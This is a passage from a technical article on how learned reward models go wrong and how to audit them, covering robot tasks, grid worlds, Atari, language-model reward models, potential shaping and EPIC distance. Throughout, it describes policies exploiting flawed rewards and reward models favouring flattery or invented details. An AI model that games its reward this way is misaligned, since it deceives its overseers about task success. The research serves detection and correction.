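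A small weight can have large effects outside the training range. Suppose the model adds 0.01 to the reward per unit of speed. If speeds in the recordings differ by at most 5, this changes the reward by at most 0.05 per step and rarely affects which trajectory scores higher. At a speed of 500, it adds 5 per step, which may be far more than the arm could gain by reaching the target. The actual model also had the wrong sign for one component of the distance to the target, but it still ranked a folded arm below a successful reach in the test data. That data included folded arms but no arms spinning that fast.

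In Itch Scratching, the robot tried to keep its tool near the itch while turning the last section of its arm in a circle. The reward model had put too much weight on the commands to two joints and had failed to distinguish signed from absolute distance.

In each task, the trained policy itself caused the distribution shift. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that good predictions on the training distribution do not guarantee good predictions on the distribution a policy produces. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) makes a similar point about benchmarks for language models. Developers usually measure a reward model's accuracy on ready-made pairs of answers, but during training it scores only the current policy's answers.

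### What made the errors worse

In Reacher, performance improved drastically when Tien's group removed all the nuisance features, such as joint angles and speeds. When they left some in, performance fell almost in proportion to the number. Removing them also raised test accuracy slightly, so the data contained some evidence against them. Removing them didn't help in Feeding, because the main error there involved the position of the spoon.

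Increasing the network size steadily improved performance only in Feeding with the largest dataset. In Reacher, performance first rose with network size and then fell below that of the smallest network.

The researchers also simulated imperfect raters. One chose between trajectories with Bradley-Terry probabilities and mislabelled fewer than 3% of the pairs. Others gave slightly less weight to early rewards, skipped pairs in which both trajectories were poor, or gave the wrong answer 10% of the time. Policies trained on the resulting rewards did much worse. Yet with Bradley-Terry choices or skipped pairs, the reward models scored at least as well on test data as models trained on perfect labels. One model with a validation accuracy of 0.995 led to worse behaviour than another that had less training data and an accuracy of 0.985.

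In Feeding, the reward learned from Bradley-Terry choices was closer to the true reward by EPIC distance on the training distribution, but further from it in the states that agents visited during reinforcement learning. More data didn't compensate for the noise and sometimes made the results worse, although the share of wrong labels stayed about the same.

Hiding relevant information had the clearest effect. In one version of Feeding, the inputs no longer showed what had happened to the food. The success rate fell from 0.973 to 0.040, as the robot learned to bring the spoon close to the mouth and spilled the food on the way. (The 0.973 is well above the 60% in the main table, probably because the researchers used a larger reward network here.)

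A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time, although, like the reward model, it couldn't see the food. The policy could learn without seeing the food because the true reward still reflected when food reached the mouth. The reward model needs information about the food because it has to predict the true reward, which depends on the food.

Itch Scratching is the task most relevant to rewards that need information about the past. To count as a scratch, a touch has to be close to the itch, stay within a maximum force, and land more than a minimum distance from the previous point of contact. A tool that only presses on the itch therefore stops earning the scratching reward.

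The reward model's input included the tool's position and force at the previous timestep. It still failed after the researchers added data, enlarged the network, removed the nuisance features and supplied perfect labels. Performance rose sharply only when they added an input called "scratched", indicating whether the robot had just made a successful scratching motion. They suspect that the network learned simple correlations that hold throughout a trajectory, instead of a relation among many variables that matter only at certain moments.

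Another possible reason is that the model lacked some of the history it needed, although Tien's group treat the input as complete. The input included the tool's position one timestep earlier, but if the tool leaves the skin between two touches, that position doesn't show where it last made contact. Whether or not the input was complete, supplying one earlier position was not enough to make the model use the past correctly.

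A reward model with a better test score doesn't always produce a better policy. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) compared five ways of learning rewards in 12 simulated control tasks. The models differed markedly in how well they predicted preferences, but the policies trained on them performed about equally well.

Zhou and Biyik used offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from existing recordings without trying actions of its own. They point out that the reward has little effect on what such methods learn if all the recordings show expert behaviour. Similar policies are therefore weak evidence that the reward models were equally good.

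### A goal that usually stands in the same place

In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) built six small grid worlds, each with a misleading clue in the training data. The reward model learns offline, meaning from comparisons within a fixed set of recordings. The agent then learns by trial and error, using the finished reward model.

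Lava-Position is the task most like the laptop example. The agent has to get through a gap in a row of lava to reach a goal square. During training, the goal was in one particular place 90% of the time, but in the test it can be elsewhere. In another task, the correct door was usually in the upper wall, and in a third, the key the agent had to fetch was usually yellow.

In the remaining three tasks, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples while the agent moves and settles when the agent stops. If the agent walks straight to the goal and stops there, still water coincides with success. But the agent can make the water settle by stopping anywhere.

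The researchers limited recordings with low returns to at most 10% of the data, since real collections also contain few serious failures. With 300 comparisons, standard preference learning averaged a return of 8.7 on the lava task with the glass of water. Results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 12.8 over five runs, because they depended on whether the reward model had learned to rely on the misleading clue. In a separate set of 25 runs, 6 failed. On Lava-Position, standard preference learning averaged 3.5 with 600 comparisons, while the best of three alternative methods averaged 7.2.

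More data helped here. Some runs still failed with 900 comparisons, but the results were much more consistent with 1,500. The difference from Reacher is probably that these recordings contained some counterexamples, such as agents that stopped away from the goal, and a larger sample contains more of them. In Reacher, a thousand more recordings of arms moving at ordinary speeds would still not include a fast-spinning arm.

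### How a small average error can lead to a large loss

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) analysed this problem mathematically in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. They assume a finite number of states and actions, and a distribution D that gives the probability of each state-action pair in the data. They also assume that the trained policy is exactly optimal for the learned reward R̂, so any loss comes from the reward and not from poor training. The error of R̂ is its average distance from the true reward R, as a fraction of the range of R:

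error = average over D of |R̂(s,a) − R(s,a)| / (max R − min R).

Regret measures how much true return the policy loses:

regret = (best return − policy's return) / (best return − worst return).

It is 0 for an optimal policy and 1 for the worst possible one.

The analysis shows that if every state-action pair has nonzero probability in D, a small enough error guarantees a small regret. But the less probable the rarest pair is, the smaller the error must be. If a pair makes up one millionth of the data, R̂ can be wrong by the whole range of R there and add only 0.000001 to the average error.

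The negative result holds for any fixed error ε and any level of regret L. If a policy has a regret of at least L, and the state-action pairs it visits have a combined probability of less than ε under the data distribution D, then some learned reward has an error below ε and makes that policy optimal.

To prove this, let R̂ equal R everywhere except on the pairs that the bad policy visits, and give each of those pairs the highest reward that R ever gives. The error on each of these pairs is at most 1, and their total probability is less than ε, so the average error is below ε. Under R̂, the bad policy gets the highest possible reward at every step, so no other policy can do better.

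Because the error is an average over D itself, even an unlimited test set from D would give the same low figure.

Suppose the robot from the earlier examples gets a true reward of 1 when the cup lands on the tray and 0 otherwise. The learned reward is the same, except that it also gives 1 for each step the gripper hovers over the spot where the cup used to be. If 5 in 10,000 recorded transitions show the gripper hovering there, the average error is 0.0005.

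As before, putting the cup on the tray at step 10 earns about 0.35 with a discount factor of 0.9. Reaching the empty spot at step 3 and staying there earns 0.9³/(1 − 0.9), or 7.29. The best policy for the learned reward therefore goes to the empty spot and never touches the cup. This policy has a true return of 0 and a regret of 1.

Rare transitions may also include the most important ones. Robot recordings contain few failures, and may contain none in which the robot performs the requested action on the wrong object.

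Better data collection doesn't always solve the problem. Suppose an environment has 100 bad policies that share no state-action pairs. Together, their state-action pairs can't make up more than 100% of the data, so at least one policy's pairs make up 1% or less. No data distribution can therefore rule out all the bad policies if the reward model is allowed an error of 0.01. Fluri et al. prove this for any allowed error ε if there are at least 1/ε such policies.

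The theorem shows that a harmful reward with a low error exists, but not that training will find it. The experiments by Tien's group are evidence that ordinary training sometimes does find one. Chance can also produce one. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) shows this with three options whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. The data contain 1,000 comparisons of the first option with the second, but only one of the first with the third.

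Under the Bradley-Terry model, a person prefers the first option to the third with probability e/(e + 1), or 73%, so there is a 27% chance that the single comparison favours the third. If it does, the best fit to the data gives the third option an infinitely higher reward than the first, and a policy that maximises the learned reward will choose the third and get a true reward of 0 instead of 1. In a test set with the same proportions, the mistake would lower expected accuracy by only about 0.05 percentage points.

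The optimizer picks the option with the highest estimated reward, which favours options whose rewards the model has overestimated. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) describes the same effect when an agent learns from recorded rewards. A poor option with very few samples can look best by chance, even if a good option has many samples.

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023), an earlier paper by the same researchers, studies rewards that are weighted sums of d known features. With n comparisons, the error in the estimated weights shrinks roughly as √(d/n). But this measure counts an error in a feature's weight only to the extent that the compared options differed in that feature. The paper also constructs a four-action problem in which choosing the action with the highest estimated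 reward loses at least 0.1 on average, for any n greater than 1.

In the example with three options, more comparisons with the third option would correct the error. The labels in Feeding were already correct, so repeating the same comparisons would change nothing. The model needed more examples of a spoon behind the person's head.

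## How can one find out what a learned reward function responds to?

Tien's group discovered the feeding robot's error by training a policy and watching where it took the spoon. Training a policy takes a lot of computing time, and running it on a real robot could hurt somebody. The test can also be inconclusive, because a bad policy may come from a bad reward or, as in HalfCheetah, from poor training. Michaud and colleagues examined the reward models directly. In 2020 they knew of no earlier attempt to use neural network interpretability methods on reward functions.

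They also expected a reward function to be easier to understand than a policy, just as a passenger on the way to the airport knows the destination but may be unable to predict the driver's next turn.

### Gradients and blurred images

A saliency map is a picture of how strongly a model's output responds to each part of its input. The simplest kind uses the gradient. For a reward model R(s,a,s′), an auditor runs one transition through the network and computes the slope of the reward with respect to each number in s, a and s′. Each slope is the rate at which the reward changes when only that number changes slightly. The auditor then draws the size of each slope as the brightness of the corresponding pixel.

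Suppose a model computes the reward as −(g′ − c)², where g′ is the gripper's position after the action and c is the cup's position before it. With the gripper at 0.5 metres and the cup at 0.2, the slope of the reward is −0.6 with respect to g′ and 0.6 with respect to c. The slope with respect to the cup's position after the action is zero. These slopes show that the model uses the cup's position before the action, so the reward does not account for any movement of the cup during the transition. But if the gripper is also at 0.2 metres, all the slopes are zero, although the model still depends on both positions. A gradient describes only tiny changes around one input, so the auditor has to look at many transitions.

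In a detailed image, an object covers many pixels and no single pixel matters much, so an auditor can use an occlusion map to test a whole region at a time. The auditor applies a Gaussian blur to one region, which replaces every pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, and records how much the reward changes. Repeating this across the image produces a heat map. The blur removes information about exactly where something is and, if the input is a stack of frames, about how that part of the image changes over time.

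Michaud et al. used gradients for small grid worlds and occlusion for Atari games. They also tried four techniques that were more elaborate, including integrated gradients and Shapley values, but these worked poorly.

Both kinds of map are best for coming up with hypotheses, because they show where a model is sensitive but not which rule it applies. To test a hypothesis, the auditor alters an input in one chosen respect, creating a counterfactual input, and checks whether the reward changes as predicted. Counterfactual inputs take longer to make than maps, but the results are more specific.

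### A reward for not seeing the goal

The first environment was a grid of 11 by 11 squares, which the reward model received as greyscale images. At the start of each episode, the program placed a goal in the top left or bottom right corner. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise.

The true reward function finds the goal in the earlier state s and checks whether the agent covers it in the later state s′. It needs s because the agent hides the goal by standing on it. The learned reward function also received both images, but its gradients were far larger for s′ than for s. If it ignored s, it could hardly be applying the true rule. The researchers guessed that it instead returns 0 if a goal is visible anywhere in s′ and 1 if not, and they tested this with three hand-made transitions.

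| Altered transition | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| No goal anywhere | 0 | Close to 1 |
| Two goals, and the agent has just reached one | 1 | Close to 0 |
| Many goals | 1 | A large negative number |

The first two results match the guess, and the third refines it. The model effectively subtracted reward for visible goals, so more goals led to a lower output. Training had only one goal, which disappeared from view exactly when the agent reached it, so rewarding the agent for reaching the goal and subtracting reward for a visible goal fitted the data equally well.

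This complicates the search for outdated state information. The correct rule depended on the earlier state s, but the network learned a rule that didn't use it. A strong response to s would have been a good sign, and removing s from the input as a precaution would have made the correct rule impossible to learn.

The researchers then tested the learned reward in a new environment, TwoGoals, which has a goal in each of the two corners. The true reward is still 1 for reaching either goal. The learned reward was now about 0 at a goal and slightly negative elsewhere, so almost every output was wrong. But a policy trained on it in TwoGoals achieved nearly the same true return as a policy trained on the true reward, because the learned reward was still higher at a goal than elsewhere.

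They also described, as a thought experiment, an environment in which the model would fail. In this environment, an object removes all the goals from the grid when the agent touches it. The learned reward would lead the agent straight to this object, because no goal would be visible afterwards, and the agent would earn a true return of 0. They did not train an agent in such an environment.

### The score display in Seaquest

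The Atari reward models predicted a reward of 1 whenever the player scored and 0 otherwise. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of blocks, the occlusion maps usually highlighted the ball, which makes sense because the player scores when the ball hits a block. In Seaquest, the maps most consistently highlighted the score display.

Breakout also has a score display, but it updates one step after the reward. The latest frame therefore shows whether the previous step earned a point, which is of little use for predicting the current reward. In Seaquest the display updates immediately, so the network only has to detect that the display's pixels have changed, not read the digits.

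When the researchers removed the display, the Breakout model's outputs stayed the same and the Seaquest model's became much noisier. The occlusion maps had correctly indicated which model would be affected. To test whether this affected behaviour, the researchers trained policies for 10 million steps in each version of each game. The reward models had all learned from images with the display.

| Game | Return after training on the true reward | Return after training on the learned reward |
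|---|---|---|
| Breakout with display | 360.3 | 141.9 |
| Breakout without display | 258.5 | 90.1 |
| Seaquest with display | 1746.0 | 712.0 |
| Seaquest without display | 934.0 | 540.0 |

Without the display, the return from the learned reward fell by 24% in Seaquest and by 37% in Breakout. Based on the maps, one would expect the larger drop in Seaquest, since the reward model's outputs in Breakout had not changed. The policies trained on the true reward also did worse without the display, so the reward model was not responsible for all of the loss. In Seaquest, the learned reward produced 58% of the true reward's return without the display, compared with 41% with it. The table gives no spread between training runs, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but the Seaquest model was clearly still of some use without its main feature.

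Michaud and colleagues concluded that their methods can predict whether a reward model's output will change, but not whether the resulting behaviour will. Saliency methods treat all changes in output as equally important. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 greatly changes the outputs without changing the best policy, and some other changes, such as potential shaping, also leave it the same. Swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states may barely change the outputs but can alter what the agent does. The researchers also warned that the methods can miss errors and give engineers a false sense of security.

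The way people use saliency maps has changed little. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that researchers typically make maps for one trained agent in a few situations and interpret them by eye. It identified only two studies that had begun to analyse such maps systematically.

### Counterfactual trajectories

Someone has to think of each hand-made input, and it may show a situation that could never occur. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Siebert, 2024) describes a way to generate comparisons automatically. A program takes part of a recorded trajectory and tries different actions from its first state. The user sees both trajectories with the average reward for each. If a car receives 4 for driving straight ahead and 2 for swerving towards the other lane, the user may suspect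 that the reward function penalises swerving.

Since the user would learn little from most alternative trajectories, the program scores each pair on six criteria and takes a weighted sum of the scores. The researchers tried 30 random sets of weights. The last column shows the set that produced the most informative explanations.

| Criterion | What raises the score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | A large difference between the two average rewards | 0.98 |
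| Proximity | Similar positions, actions and objects in both versions | 0.98 |
| Sparsity | Few steps in total | 0.85 |
| Diversity | A length, starting time and direction of change unlike those of earlier examples | 0.58 |
| State importance | A starting state in which the policy strongly prefers some actions | 0.53 |
| Realisticness | A high reward for the alternative compared with the original | 0.30 |

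Validity (how much two trajectories differ in reward) and proximity (how similar the trajectories are) are hard to achieve together, because nearly identical trajectories usually earn similar rewards. A pair that scores high on both is useful because a small change in behaviour has caused a large change in reward.

The researchers compared three ways of finding alternatives. The most thorough adapts Monte Carlo tree search, a method from game-playing programs that simulates many possible continuations and explores the promising ones further. It took about 15 seconds per explanation and reached an average quality of 1.44. A simpler method, which deviates from the original for three actions and then follows the trained policy, took 5 seconds and reached 1.32. Choosing random actions reached 1.10.

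They tested the explanations on a reward learned from 1,000 expert demonstrations in a grid world, where the agent rescues people from a burning building. A neural network stood in for the human user. It received 46 features of each trajectory, such as the average distance from an object, and learned from 800 explanations to predict the rewards of new trajectories. The explanations from the tree search worked best, but the correlation between predicted and actual rewards was at most 0.60. Of the six criteria, the weight on validity was most closely related to how much the network learned.

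Wehner and colleagues did not test whether people learn anything from the explanations, and they studied only one reward function in one environment. The method is also less useful for the errors in this article's earlier examples, because the two trajectories differ only in the agent's actions. Like corrections to the arm's movement, they can't show whether the reward function responds to a laptop or to the spot where it stands unless the robot moves the laptop.

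### Altered instructions and videos

When a robot reward model receives a video and a written instruction, an auditor can test it by changing the instruction and keeping the video the same. *CriticHack* (2026) reports such a test on Robometer, the model from the first section that scores sampled video frames. A robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, but in some recordings it opened the top one. This is a wrong-object failure, in which the robot performs the requested action on the wrong object.

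All of Robometer's scores collapsed when the instruction was unrelated, so they do depend on the instruction. But when the instruction named the top drawer, the scores rose for recordings in which the robot opened the middle drawer and barely changed for those in which it opened the top one. Robometer recognised the kind of task but not which drawer the instruction meant, an error that testing only with an unrelated instruction could miss.

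The researchers also tried subtracting the score for the top-drawer instruction from the score for the middle-drawer instruction. If the model connected the words with the right drawer, the difference should be larger for successful recordings than for wrong-drawer ones. With the original instruction alone, a randomly chosen success outscored a randomly chosen wrong-drawer recording about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The subtraction reduced this to 19%, so it ranked most pairs in the wrong order.

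RoboReward-8B, which scores whole videos from 1 to 5, had the same weakness. When the instruction was to open the top drawer, its scores averaged 4.83 for videos of the robot opening that drawer and 4.91 for videos of the robot opening the middle drawer.

Editing a video can show whether a reward model responds to progress or just to the look of a successful recording. *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling* (2026) introduces a reward model called DiTaR and tests it on expert videos with shuffled sections or repeated frames. A repeated frame still looks like part of an expert's performance, but nothing in the scene changes. DiTaR's reward fell after every edit in both sets of 16 videos.

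The same test exposed weaknesses in two earlier models. VIPER, which scores a video by how well a video-prediction network can predict it, gave higher rewards when frames were repeated, probably because a still scene is easy to predict. A robot trained on such a reward might learn to stop moving, although the test measured only the scores. Another model, Diffusion Reward, responded little to either repetition or shuffling.

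### Features inside the network

Most recent audits concern reward models for language models, which score written answers. Some researchers look for the features these large networks compute internally, and a second network called a sparse autoencoder can help. It converts the numbers in one layer of the reward model into a much longer list in which nearly all entries are zero, and it is trained so that the original numbers can be recovered from the few nonzero entries. Each entry may then correspond to something a person can recognise, such as an apology or a web address.

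Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *SAFER*, used an autoencoder with 16,384 features, of which at most 64 are active at a time. They ran pairs of chosen and rejected answers through a reward model for safety and gave each feature a score:

score = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C).

Here h⁺ is the feature's total activation on the chosen answers, h⁻ is its total on the rejected answers, and C is the average of h⁺ + h⁻ over all features. If a feature has totals of 30 and 10 and C is 20, the score is 20/60, or 0.33. C prevents rarely active features from getting extreme scores.

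A high score shows that a feature correlates with the preferred answer, as spurious features also do, but not that the model uses the feature to compute the reward. Shi's group tested their 32 safety features by reversing the labels of the pairs that scored as most supportive of safety on these features, then training new reward models. Safety scores dropped sharply while scores for ordinary chat hardly changed, so the features could be used to find influential training examples. However, the researchers kept only features that a language model had rated as highly relevant to safety, which excluded the irrelevant ones that an auditor looking for spurious features would want to see.

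In an earlier audit, *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, Riggs and Brinkmann (2024) used a quick approximation to estimate the effect of about 32,000 features per layer. They then switched off the 300 most promising features one at a time and measured the actual change in reward. One feature was active when the answer contained "I don't know", and switching that feature off for one answer raised the reward from 4.79 to 6.02.

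They used other features to manipulate the score. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France increased its reward, and so did telling the user "You're right". Including a web address lowered it. A reader of the article searched the training data and found 940 pairs in which only the rejected answer contained a web address beginning with "https://", and 199 in which only the preferred answer did. Penalising addresses would therefore have favoured the preferred answer in 83% of those pairs.

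Switching off the features, even several at once, often closed only part of the gap in reward. Another reader asked whether the autoencoder was better than looking at high-scoring answers, guessing what they had in common and editing an answer to check. Riggs replied that features can reveal accidental changes in an edited answer, such as a missing full stop, but the article does not compare the two methods.

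An auditor can look inside the model with less computation by splitting the reward into contributions from the network's components. In many of these models, the last step multiplies a list of numbers h by fixed weights w and adds a constant. Since h is the sum of the components' outputs, the reward is also a sum, and each component has a definite share of it. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, compared these shares with the results of activation patching, in which the auditor replaces a component's activity on one answer with its activity on another and measures how much the reward changes.

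Measuring a component's direct contribution to the reward and replacing its activity gave different results. In one pair of answers, a component in the last layer contributed the most, 5.60 units of reward, but replacing its activity had almost no effect. Replacing the activity of a component in the first layer changed the reward by 30.31 units, although its direct contribution was unremarkable. Across 64 components, the average rank correlation between the two measures was −0.26 in one reward model and −0.03 in the other. Other parts of the network can compensate for a missing late component, but all later layers depend on the first ones. The experiment used only three pairs of answers per model, but it supports the same conclusion as in 2020, that contributions are useful for generating hypotheses and testing them requires an intervention.

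*What's In My Human Feedback?* applies autoencoders to seven preference datasets to find out which preferences each dataset can measure and which ones the raters actually expressed. This could reveal a suspicious correlation before anyone trains a reward model on the data. But an audit of the preference data alone would miss biases that a reward model inherits from the language model it was built on. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined 10 reward models and traced differences in the values they favour to the language models they were built on.

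### Searching for biases automatically

When the inputs are text, an auditor can have a language model write the counterfactuals, which makes it practical to test thousands of them. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) used generated answers to school mathematics problems to test five reward models for known biases. They paired a wrong answer with a short correct one, then with a longer version of the same correct answer. The extra length should not change which answer scores higher.

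An older model scored long answers higher, as expected. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove this bias, had the opposite one and sometimes ranked a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers reduced the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. The researchers also found biases towards particular positions in a list of answers and towards the writing styles of particular language models.

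Such tests find only the biases that somebody thought to look for. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, automated the choice of hypotheses as well. Their system worked on Skywork-V2-8B, then the top model on a leading benchmark, in five steps:

1. A language model reads answers with their rewards and suggests attributes that high-scoring answers have in common.
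2. Another model rewrites answers with and without each attribute, changing as little else as possible.
3. The reward model scores both versions, and a separate language model judges which one is better.
4. The system keeps attributes that the reward model likes and the judge dislikes, and proposes variations on them.
5. After several rounds, three different rewriting models produce new pairs for a final test.

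The fourth step led to the discovery that the reward model favored extra spaces between words, which few people would have thought to test. The system began with the hypothesis that the model favored spelling mistakes, but adding them lowered the reward by 0.40 on average. Repeated words lowered it by 0.76, while extra spaces raised it by 0.91. The final hypothesis was about triple spaces, which raised the reward by 0.41 although the judge preferred them in only 3% of pairs.

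The search produced 17 candidates on 7 of the 20 topics, and 10 passed the final statistical test. In a related check, the reward model's scores were an average of 2.52 higher for answers with invented details about events that never happened, while the judge preferred those answers only 16% of the time. In a separate test with artificial biases, the system had trouble suggesting attributes that appeared in very few or nearly all of the sampled answers. This search could therefore also miss a spurious feature that is present in every sampled answer.

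A plausible explanation of a reward model's preference can still be wrong. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to explain why a reward model prefers one answer to another, then tested each explanation by having a model rewrite the answers. An explanation passed only if adding the supposedly rewarded behaviour to the lower-scoring answer raised its score and removing it from the higher-scoring answer lowered that answer's score. This is stricter than testing additions alone, because if the rewriting model simply made every answer more polished, both scores might rise and the explanation would fail.

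Even after the system was trained on the results of such tests, its explanations passed in both directions only 38 to 48% of the time, depending on the models. Explanations from GPT-4o, which did not have this training, passed 35 to 38% of the time. Some of the explanations that passed were very specific. From 50 pairs of answers, the researchers identified six potential biases in one reward model, including a preference for more assertive wording, such as "You should expect around 70% accuracy" instead of "You can expect".

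These searches cover far more hypotheses than three hand-made grid-world transitions, but they have the same limit that Michaud and colleagues found, because they measure changes in score rather than effects on a trained policy. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a language model trained on the reward may never learn some of the biases, because it would hardly ever produce the relevant text. For example, a model that never writes triple spaces gets no extra reward for them, so it doesn't learn to write them. He and colleagues used their findings to retrain reward models and improved the models' scores on tests of reward hacking, but this is also evidence about the reward models, not about policies trained on them.

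Nadaf has proposed an experiment that deliberately leaves one aspect of quality out of a reward model's evaluation, uses an audit to predict which aspect a policy will neglect, and then trains a policy on the reward to test the prediction. Nadaf had not run this experiment when the paper appeared in April 2026.

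## When does a dependence on the wrong feature leave the best behaviour unchanged?

A reward model can be wrong almost everywhere and still make the right policy optimal, as in the TwoGoals grid. An auditor who sees a model respond to an object's old position therefore has to check whether the extra reward adds up over a trajectory or cancels out.

### Rewards that cancel out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied designers who add rewards to guide a slow learner. Take any function Φ that assigns a number, called the potential, to each state. Potential shaping adds

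F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for every transition. The agent receives the discounted potential of the state it enters and pays back the potential of the state it leaves. Over two steps, the added rewards come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] = γ²Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₀).

The potential of the middle state cancels. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) is left, and the first term shrinks to zero as T grows if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. Every trajectory from s₀ therefore loses the same amount, Φ(s₀), so all policies keep their order. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides about the 1999 paper, adds that nearly optimal policies also stay nearly optimal, because the gaps between policies don't change.

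Suppose a robot moves along a line of three places, A, B and C, with discount factor γ = 0.9. It starts at A and gets a reward of 1 for entering C, which ends the episode. An object used to stand at B, and the reward model still responds to that place. If the response is potential shaping with Φ(B) = 5 and Φ = 0 elsewhere, the step from A to B earns 0.9 · 5 = 4.5, and the step from B to C earns 1 − 5 = −4. The whole path returns 4.5 + 0.9 · (−4) = 0.9, the same as under the true reward. A robot that waits at B forever also earns 4.5 for arriving, but then loses 0.5 at every step. Those losses have a discounted total of 4.5, so its return is 0, which is also the true return for waiting.

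Suppose the model instead gives a bonus b for each step that ends in B. Waiting there returns b/(1 − 0.9) = 10b, and the path to C returns b + 0.9. If b exceeds 0.1, the best policy is to stay at the old position forever. A bonus of 0.2 is therefore enough to keep the agent from going on to C, even though a potential of 5 leaves the best policy unchanged.

Klassen's slides quote a 1998 case in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards a goal but did not penalise it for driving away. The bicycle rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

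An auditor should check whether the agent loses the reward again when it leaves. The faulty reward from the first section, the negative of the gripper's distance from the cup's old position, is harmful because it favours being near the empty spot at every step. A model that rewarded each approach to that spot and subtracted the right amount for each departure would be harmless, although a saliency map might highlight the same pixels for both.

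Ng and his co-authors also proved the converse, that apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, no other change is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged unless one knows more about the environment. A plain bonus of 0.05 leaves the best policy on this line unchanged, but the theorem does not guarantee this in other environments.

### How the cancellation can fail

In finite episodes, the potential of every terminal state must be zero, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out. Suppose the program cuts every episode off after 10 steps, with the robot at B. The potential at B is then never subtracted, so waiting returns 0.9¹⁰ · 5 = 1.74, compared with 0.9 for going to C. Going to C is better only if episodes last at least 17 steps.

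Adding a constant to every reward causes the same problem in tasks that can end. In an endless task it is harmless, because it amounts to shaping with the same potential everywhere. But if each step on the line earns an extra 1 and the episode ends at C, waiting returns 10 and taking the path returns only 2.8. In preference learning, comparisons of equally long clips don't determine the level of the reward, so an engineer who trains an agent on such a reward in episodes that end on success has to set the level another way.

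The potential can change over time without breaking the guarantee, and it can depend on where the object stood in the first frame, since that location is fixed for the episode. But the potential subtracted when the robot leaves a state must match the potential added when it arrived. Suppose B is on a side branch and C is one step from A. Going straight to C returns 1. A detour to B and back returns 0.81 if the potential of 5 added at B is subtracted when the robot leaves. If the model detects on the way out that the object is gone and drops the potential to 0, the robot keeps the 4.5 it gained after discounting, and the detour returns 5.31. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) makes the general point that a one-time bonus can't accumulate but can still change which trajectory is best.

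Even specialists have made mistakes about this. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) mentions a method for converting other bonuses into potentials. According to a 2022 analysis, that method could change the optimal policy after all.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Subtracting one reward from the other is a poor way to compare them, since harmless shaping can make the difference as large as one likes. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance called EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It first brings each reward into a canonical form that is the same for all potential-shaped versions:

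C(R)(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + E[γR(s′,A,S′) − R(s,A,S′) − γR(S,A,S′)].

E stands for an average over an action A and two states, S and S′, all drawn independently. If shaping lowers every reward for leaving s by Φ(s), it lowers the average reward for leaving s by the same amount, so subtracting that average cancels the change. The term with s′ removes γΦ(s′) in the same way, and the last term removes the remaining constant.

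The second step computes the correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over a set of transitions, called the coverage distribution, and converts it to the Pearson distance √((1 − ρ)/2). The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards and 1 for exactly opposite ones. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant does not change the correlation, so it does not change the EPIC distance.

Suppose all nine pairs of places on the line count equally and every transition that ends in C earns 1. The canonical true reward is then 2/3 for transitions that end in C and −1/3 for the others. The version with Φ(B) = 5 has the same canonical reward, so its distance is 0. A plain bonus of 0.05 gives a distance of 0.02, and a bonus of 0.2 gives 0.09. Only the bonus of 0.2 keeps the robot at B, but the distances alone don't show where between the two bonuses the behaviour changes.

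Gleave and his co-authors proved an upper limit on the true return lost by optimising the wrong reward. The limit is proportional to the EPIC distance, to 16/(1 − γ) (160 for γ = 0.9), and to a number K that grows when the coverage distribution rarely includes the transitions that the optimal policies make. The guarantee is therefore useful only when the distance is very small.

Their main experiment used PointMaze, in which a simulated point has to get around a wall to reach a goal. They measured each reward's distance from the true reward on transitions from random actions, from an expert, and from a mixture of the two. Then they trained policies on each reward, both in the original maze and in one with the wall moved.

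| Reward | EPIC, random | EPIC, expert | EPIC, mixture | True return, original / changed maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.19 / −6.59 |
| Regression | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 | −5.47 / −6.30 |
| Preference learning | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.06 | −5.57 / −5.04 |
| Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, states only | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.40 | −27.3 / −22.7 |
| Mirage | 0.02 | 0.00005 | 0.40 | −30.4 / −29.1 |

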